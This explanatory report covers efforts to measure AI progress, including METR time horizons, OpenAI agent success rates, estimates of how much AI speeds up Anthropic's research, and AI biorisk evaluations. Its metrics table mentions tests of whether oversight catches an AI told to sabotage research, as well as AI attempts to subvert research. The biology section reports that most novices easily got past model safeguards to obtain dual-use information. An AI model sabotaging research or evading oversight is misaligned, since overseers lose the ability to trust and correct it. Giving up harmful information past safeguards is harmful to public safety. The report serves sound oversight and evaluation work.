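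METR also tested tasks that require judgement, and AI did worse on these. Models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, an improvement on the "clearly below the bar" rating for models from a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

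AI may be better at METR's original tasks partly because of how companies train it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times and the training process rewards its successes. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of programming and mathematics. METR also needed tasks a computer could check, so its chart mostly tracks the kind of work that is easiest to train AI to do. Kwa acknowledges that this makes it hard not to overestimate how well models will do in real work.

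### How agents do on real tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measured the outcomes of work its researchers gave to AI agents. An AI system reads the records of each session, judges whether the agent succeeded, and estimates how long the task would have taken a person. The results leave out sessions where the outcome was uncertain.

OpenAI published new figures in November in a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026). The first two rows below show the share of tasks in each group that agents completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are rough estimates of the time horizons those shares imply. They use the same type of curve as METR and assume that tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

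| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Two data points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than any of the tasks in the table. But an agent that succeeds on fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks clearly doesn't have a time horizon of a working week on OpenAI's everyday work.

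The type of task matters at least as much as its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, misread the second figure as meaning that agents failed the other 75% of these tasks. Agents may have finished some of them with a researcher's help. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

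OpenAI's description is also easy to misread. In September, the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the table, since a system that can do such tasks may still often fail at them.

### Naam's criticism of the chart

The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data like these contradict both METR's chart and the forecasts based on it. He calculates that, at 80% success, the time horizons expected from the trend are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's, and he says the gap is growing. Google's figures come from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

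Naam doesn't blame METR, which he credits with trying to make its tests more realistic. He thinks forecasters had to rely on tidy benchmark tasks because they had nothing better, and that they should now change their minds.

Naam's ratios are large partly because the time horizons in real work are so short. In another comparison, he puts the best models' 80% time horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That makes OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes and Google's about nine. OpenAI's October success rates imply about 16 minutes, which is close to 12, so Naam's reading of OpenAI's data seems about right.

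The other half of his comparison is weaker. The 26.7 hours and the horizons behind the ratios of 33 and 41 are estimates of a model's time horizon based on its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements. METR did measure Mythos Preview, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, a smaller gap but still far too large to ignore, though it compares an older Anthropic model on METR's tasks with OpenAI's models on OpenAI's work.

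Whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate used. At 80%, OpenAI's implied time horizon barely changed between March and October, which supports Naam. At 50%, it rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months, similar to the pace on METR's chart. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rates will understate the improvement.

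### Replies to Naam

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, including that ECI scores may not be a good way to estimate time horizons and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If it is, data from the other two companies would be a poor guide to the best models. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check whether it is far ahead. He calls this lack of detail irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

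The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible, which could explain much of the gap at 80%. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to find a result that isn't in the data. If one request in seven were impossible, an agent would have to complete 93% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in four were impossible, even a perfect agent would complete only 75%, so its 80% time horizon would be zero. METR's tasks have much less of this problem, because a person has completed most of them.

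OpenAI and METR may not be measuring the same kind of hour either. METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, and METR thinks they probably take longer than a professional would on similar work in their own job. OpenAI's agents work on projects that its researchers already know well. If the AI system that estimates human time is estimating how long those researchers would take, an hour of work at OpenAI could correspond to several hours on METR's chart.

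These objections make the gap smaller but probably don't remove it. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. A manager deciding what to hand over to an agent should therefore give OpenAI's figures more weight than METR's chart. OpenAI's figures can't replace the chart as a measure of the trend since 2019, because they cover less than a year and the tasks keep changing. OpenAI could help settle how much of the gap is due to AI by giving a sample of the same tasks to researchers working alone and publishing their success rate.

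## Why is it hard to tell how much AI is speeding up AI research?

A company can know how often its AI agents finish their tasks without knowing how much faster its research is going. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, but METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Both figures can be right, because writing code is only part of research, which is just one of the things that make models better.

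### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything else, such as choosing experiments and working out what the results mean. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, it takes two and a half hours instead of 20. The week's work then takes 22.5 hours instead of 40, so the researcher gets through it about 1.8 times as fast. The general formula is

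1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Even if the coding took no time at all, the researcher would only be twice as fast, because the other 20 hours would remain.

The overall speedup depends heavily on how much of the work is coding. If coding is a quarter of the work, the work as a whole goes 1.3 times faster. If it is half, the figure is 1.8, and if it is three quarters, 2.9. AI may also help with the other tasks. When coding is half the work, making the other half one and a half times faster raises the overall speedup from 1.8 to 2.5. But if AI speeds up only the coding, and the researcher has to spend five extra hours a week checking that code, the overall speedup falls from 1.8 to about 1.5.

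Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This figure measures the amount of code, not the speed of writing it. The researcher in the example finishes 1.8 times as many projects, and so writes only 1.8 times as much code if each project needs as much as before. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that people at Anthropic now write far more code for each project. Some of the extra code may be for useful experiments that nobody would have had time to program by hand, and some may be padding.

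Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate how much eight times as much code increases research output. A common model multiplies the square root of the amount of code by the square root of the amount of other work. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. All of Kwa's models gave a multiplier above two for coding agents alone. But he assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the formula gives exactly two. Kwa also notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

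Speeding up researchers doesn't speed up model progress by the same amount, either. Cotra calculated how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for that to happen. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

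Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If that matters as much as their own work, then in Cotra's simple model they must work four to nine times faster to make AI progress two to three times faster, because the first number is the square of the second. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she raises the figure to about ten, though she calls that estimate very uncertain.

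The same steps can run forwards from the coding figures, leaving out the last adjustment and giving every pair of inputs equal weight.

| | Coding eight times faster | Eight times as much useful code |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' output | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Pace of improvement in methods | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Pace of improvement in models | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

These are illustrations rather than estimates for Anthropic, but they show that a company could write eight times as much code while its models improved only 20% to 30% faster. If AI has roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic, it is probably helping with much more than code, or the weights in this simple model are wrong.

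### What staff say about their own speed

Another way to estimate the speedup is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. In October, Anthropic staff answered informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, by reacting with emojis. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

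Cotra points out that 12 is close to her estimate of ten, but her estimate is so uncertain that the match only weakly supports either number.

People can also mean different things by "12 times faster". One engineer may mean how quickly she writes code, and another how many people it would take to replace the AI. Cotra's figure means that researchers do everything, including thinking, reading and typing, ten times as fast. She thinks this speedup would be worth much more than hiring nine colleagues for each researcher, since a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done as one person.

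The same problem came up with an earlier survey, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to say more precisely what it and its leaders believed, and why, and suggested that an outside organisation run such surveys.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. The report argued that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey had too few participants, overly coarse answer options, and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that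 AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

### METR's trials with software developers

A controlled trial can avoid relying on people's opinions. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

The developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, and outside experts predicted 38% to 39%, according to METR's summary on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education channel. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the size of the slowdown was uncertain (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

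METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to speed up work in both groups, though the confidence interval for each group included no effect.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
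| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR warned that these results probably understated how much AI helped, because developers had become reluctant to work without it. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

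A few missing tasks like that can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has five tasks that each take four hours by hand and three and a half hours with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI would cut her total time from 40 hours to 19.5, a saving of 51%. If she left the long task out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of only 12.5%.

The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks he had to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

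METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said the new data suggested a "material acceleration" but called the trial's method unreliable. METR is considering making trials shorter and better paid, setting the tasks instead of letting developers choose them, and having each developer work either with AI or without it throughout. People who hate working without AI could still refuse to join, and finding willing participants gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

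### What METR found at Anthropic

In 2026 METR tried a different approach and studied a whole company, Anthropic. The assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's staff saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try them.

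The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The assessment produced several numbers that readers can easily mix up.

| Pace compared with before | What the figure means |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Main estimate from the index |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | 95% confidence interval for that estimate |
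| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Range of estimates from other ways of analysing the scores |
| 1.4 times | Estimate with models from all developers included |
| About 2 times | Overall judgement of most of the METR team, including evidence the public can't see |
| 1.3 to 3 times | Figures that METR said would not surprise it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only how precisely METR knew each model's score. A point on the index has no fixed meaning, so METR also had to make an assumption about whether a gain near the top is worth the same as one lower down. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is assumed to be distributed, and METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

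Even careful readers can confuse the ranges. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, but it was METR's judgement of which values would be unsurprising.

The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations, according to METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

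News reports also tend to open with the estimate and leave its conditions for later. Chan and Huamani (2026) began their Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. They explained further down that the figure was for well-specified tasks, and that METR might be overstating the acceleration if messier work had not sped up as much.

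### Is AI the cause?

METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is also easy to misread as a claim that AI does 80% of Anthropic's research. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but it thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

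nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments on the forum LessWrong, offered another explanation after METR's assessment came out. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Nobody credited AI agents for that, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from training its models to reason, only later.

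This fits the lower figure for all developers quite well. If OpenAI had its speed-up in 2024, part of it was already in the earlier trend, so the later industry-wide rise would look smaller. But METR also thinks that other causes mattered in late 2025. It is harder to explain why Anthropic's pace was still high a year later. METR thinks AI is the cause, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking so.

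Judging by the public models alone, Anthropic might also have made one big leap with Mythos and then carried on at its old pace. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out, because they kept rising quickly afterwards. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump combined with a smaller lasting increase, to 1.63 times the earlier pace, matched the data quite well.

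More data might not show whether faster progress comes from AI speeding up research or from a one-off improvement in training, because either could raise the pace once and then leave it steady. AI's help might be expected to keep raising the pace as models get better, but Cotra argues that discoveries get harder, so researchers need more and more of that help just to maintain a faster pace.

METR saw evidence that might help, including estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks, but could not describe it publicly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive, though he accepted that redacting them made METR's work harder to check. He also agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

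### Anthropic's threshold

Uncertainty about the pace matters because of Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which depends on whether the company observes or expects a doubling. Anyone trying to find out in 2026 whether Anthropic had met the threshold would have had to follow these statements:

| Date in 2026 | Source | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
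| August | Private version of the same report | The central estimate was just below two, but it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher |
| Early November | Anthropic's S-1 filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |
| November 5 | METR's assessment | Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks |
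| November 6 | Cotra | Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already |
| November 10 | Anthropic's amended S-1 filing | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected |

The public and private versions of the August report gave quite different impressions. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public wording was defensible because this is less than two, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic said privately that its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Overall, METR thought the public report "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

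In the amended S-1 of November 10, Anthropic said it had based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, so the company could say it had met the threshold without agreeing with Cotra that progress had already doubled. But outsiders can't check a forecast about models they haven't seen, and Anthropic redacted details of its forecasts.

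METR's estimate and the threshold also use different baselines. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's average, a pace 1.9 times METR's baseline would be only about 1.6 times Anthropic's. METR warned that its comparison period may have been unusually slow.

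The documents do not show that Anthropic contradicted itself or that its progress suddenly doubled between August and November, though someone who read only the headlines could reasonably think so. Seeing why requires knowing that there were two versions of the August report, that "expected" and "observed" both count, and that METR and Anthropic measured from different periods. Estimates from other sources had also been changing. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's assessment.

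### Will the feedback loop get stronger?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, the pace may not double again. Suppose each new generation of models makes research twice as effective, and the first generation takes 12 months to develop. Whether later generations arrive faster depends on how much harder each one is to develop than the one before.

| Research needed for each new generation | Months to develop four generations in turn |
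|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much as the last | 12, 9, 7, 5 |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 41 |

AI helps equally in all three rows, but progress speeds up only in the top one. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research without setting off an intelligence explosion.

Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect the speed-up to compound as better models give researchers more help. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind that finding too, so outsiders can't easily judge how reliable it is.

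Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about the loop, though he agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer. He breaks the loop into three links: better models have to add research labour, the extra labour has to produce more effective research, and that research has to produce better models.

The evidence is strongest that better models add labour, and Davidson says this effect is much stronger than he used to think. He changed his mind less about whether extra labour leads to more effective research, because researchers may run short of computing power. Some economists had argued that extra labour would make little difference unless computing power also grew faster. Davidson thinks METR's results rule out that strong view, since progress roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power. But a shortage could still slow progress later.

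He also says that some improvements may only work, or only show their value, in very large models. AI could come up with many such ideas quickly, but a company would still need to train a large model to test them. Brinsa similarly argues that experiments that now take an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

Davidson became only a little more optimistic that better research leads to better models. He concludes that the loop "could go either way". Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times faster, which he thinks is more than people can handle.

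Human judgement may be another limit. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". If people still have to decide which experiments matter, they may become the bottleneck as AI speeds up everything else. As in the coding example, if their decisions take up a tenth of the work and AI can't speed them up, research can't go more than ten times faster.

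### What companies could measure instead

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that would show more than the amount of code or a benchmark score.

| Type | What companies or outsiders would measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; how people, AI and mixed teams compare on them; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; signs of misaligned behaviour; how much less computing power it takes to reach a given score |
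| Surveys | Staff views on how AI helps them; how far AI is involved in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; how often AI's work has defects under different levels of oversight; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| The company as a whole | The number of researchers and how their performance varies; how the company divides its computing power among activities; computing power's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

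Records of how researchers spend their time would show what share of their work is coding, which is the number missing from the coding example. Nobody outside a company knows whether it is a quarter or three quarters. The records would also show whether researchers spend the time AI saves them on new experiments or on checking its work. Chan and colleagues suggest software that tracks this automatically, though it would raise privacy concerns.

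Computing power's share of research spending is easier to calculate. If a company spends $8 billion on computing power and $2 billion on researchers, the share is 80%. A rise to 90% could mean that AI is replacing human work, or that the company bought more chips for larger training runs. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together.

Their paper, which is as much about oversight as speed, defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. If a company gives AI a larger role in important decisions while finding more defects in the AI's work, the gap is probably growing, whether or not research is twice as fast. They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up work on making models more capable, since safety may be harder to measure and therefore harder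 to automate.

Most of these measurements depend on the companies' cooperation. Outsiders can estimate from public sources how many staff the companies have and how much computing power they use, but can't see how often AI's errors get past reviewers. Where figures are too sensitive to publish, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

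## Why is it hard to tell how much AI raises biological risk?

METR could compare new models with old ones to judge whether AI was speeding up AI research. Researchers can't similarly count outbreaks to measure the biological risk from AI, because nobody has traced a large one to an AI model's help. They instead test what they safely can, such as how well a model answers questions about viruses or whether it helps beginners in a laboratory, and then have to work out what the results mean for the chance of an outbreak.

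AI's effect on biological risk is hard to measure because an attack has several stages, and AI may help more with some than with others. Suppose someone has to complete five stages, with a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI raises the chance at one stage to 90%, the total rises to about 6%. If it raises the chance at every stage to 60%, the total rises to about 8%. If one stage remains impossible, help with the others makes no difference. A study of a single stage can't show which case is closest to the truth.

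### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a benchmark from SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological threats. It has 279 questions about how to solve problems with virology experiments. The designers tried to write questions whose answers aren't on the internet, and left out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the documentation for a recent AI model, therefore describes the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

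Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI (Ho and Berg, 2025). The scoring is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time will get all of five statements right only 24% of the time, while someone who is right 90% of the time will do so 59% of the time, so a model can score more than twice as high as an expert without knowing twice as much.

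By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of the virologists who took the test, even on questions in their own specialities. Results for other models aren't always comparable, because 172 of the questions need an image. Beam's developers, for example, used only the other 107, on which experts scored 21.1%.

Ho and Berg think the VCT is more informative than the other common biology benchmarks. In part of LAB-Bench, one of those benchmarks, the model has to find errors that were added to published laboratory instructions, though a real user could look up the correct version. A low score on any of these tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is hard to interpret, so Ho and Berg are wary of drawing conclusions from one.

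For example, suppose that 10 out of 100 AI models could seriously help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and that all 10 pass a test. If half of the other 90 also pass, then none of the models that fail could give that help. But a model that passes has only an 18% chance of being able to, because only 10 of the 55 that pass can.

### Plans that nobody carries out

Some researchers ask people to write a plan for an attack, with or without AI, and have experts grade it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early studies. In the first, from 2023, students used chatbots but weren't compared with people who had only the internet. The research organisation RAND added that comparison in a study of 45 people, and OpenAI did the same with 100, half of them biologists with PhDs. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from AI.

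A much larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026), tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 people, who planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 140 of them worked on biology. They had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some had only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. The experts who graded the plans didn't know which ones had involved AI.

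Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology, the lowest result of the four fields. But the graders judged that 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans contained instructions at the level of an expert teacher. A model can apparently give excellent explanations without making a beginner's plan much better, perhaps because the beginner could have found similar explanations online.

The study counted an improvement from AI as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the grading scale, both for people writing a new plan and for those revising an old one. If AI had improved every plan by 8% of the scale, the study would still have reported "no material uplift".

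The graders also had to estimate how likely each plan was to succeed. Nobody can check those estimates, because carrying out the plans would be dangerous and wrong.

Trials with experts have sometimes found larger effects. In a trial of 33 people described in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Graders considered none of the plans fully workable. Experts may benefit more because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. They also need less help, so the same amount of uplift could matter more for them than for a beginner who is far from being able to do the work.

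### Beginners in a laboratory

Active Site went further by having 153 novices do the physical work in an eight-week trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The novices spent up to four hours a day, five days a week, in the laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They worked alone and without instructions for the experiments. The internet-only group had 76 people, and the AI group had 77, who used models without the filters that usually block dangerous requests.

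Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each of three core tasks that served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants used a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
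| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row gives the trial's main result. Only nine people completed all the core tasks, four with AI and five without. If two more people in the AI group had done so, that group would have come out ahead. At least one review of the research wrongly says that neither group completed all the core tasks.

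The trial therefore can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from a cut of about three quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* warns that people may read such results as "no risk" when the study was unable to detect the risk.

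The secondary results are more favourable to AI. People with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group grew cells, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. But when researchers compare many results, one or two may look significant by chance.

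After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. This evidence is weaker because the analysis wasn't planned in advance, but it gives reason to doubt that the AI of 2025 made a huge difference to the average beginner.

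An attacker may not be an average beginner, though. If success at one core task were unrelated to success at another, then based on the rates in the table, we would expect only one or two people in the AI group and about one in the internet group to complete all three. In fact, four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did. This is partly because participants had to grow cells before they could produce a virus, but it also suggests that a few people were good at all the core tasks. The trial was far too small to show how much AI helps people like that.

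The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. But a determined attacker could spend much longer than eight weeks and use better models.

### What held the AI group back

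One explanation for the result is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. The participants' opinions partly support this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do an experiment teaches things that a chatbot's text can't. During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

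But a reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle in the trial than it first appeared. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right materials from a list before starting the lab work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the lab work. But the laboratory notebooks showed that many people had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked.

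The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41% (12 out of 29), not 21% (12 out of 56). Those 29 may have been more careful than the others, so we can't assume that everyone would have done as well with the right materials. But a person could choose the right materials using only a computer, and AI has improved a lot at that kind of work since 2025.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They think people can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They point out that thousands of students, including some in high school, compete each year to engineer biological systems.

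The trial partly supports them. More than half the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to require a mentor. But fewer than a fifth of either group assembled the DNA correctly. The participants worked without the teammates and teachers that students in a competition usually have.

Participants also may not have used the models as well as they could have. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a model might have spotted a problem in one. But people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, so more use alone may not have been enough.

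### A fourfold gain on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in a study that involved no laboratory work. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

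*Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. (The ratio of those rounded figures is only 3.4. The ratio of the odds is about 3.9, which is closer to the published number.)

This fourfold improvement is a gain of 12 percentage points, while the gain for growing cells in the Active Site trial was about 14. The first sounds much more impressive because the novices started from almost nothing. The tasks are too different to tell which result reflects more help, but headlines reporting a fourfold improvement in one study and no significant effect in the other make the results seem more different than they are.

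The computer study also had few participants for its eight sets of problems. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer tasks. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better than most beginners at getting useful answers from them.

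AI working alone often did better than the novices using it, so a model's benchmark score is a poor guide to what a beginner can do with that model. The novices may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. But almost 90% of them reported little difficulty getting past safeguards to obtain information that could be used for harm as well as good.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

Before anyone knew the results of the Active Site trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their median predictions.

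| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

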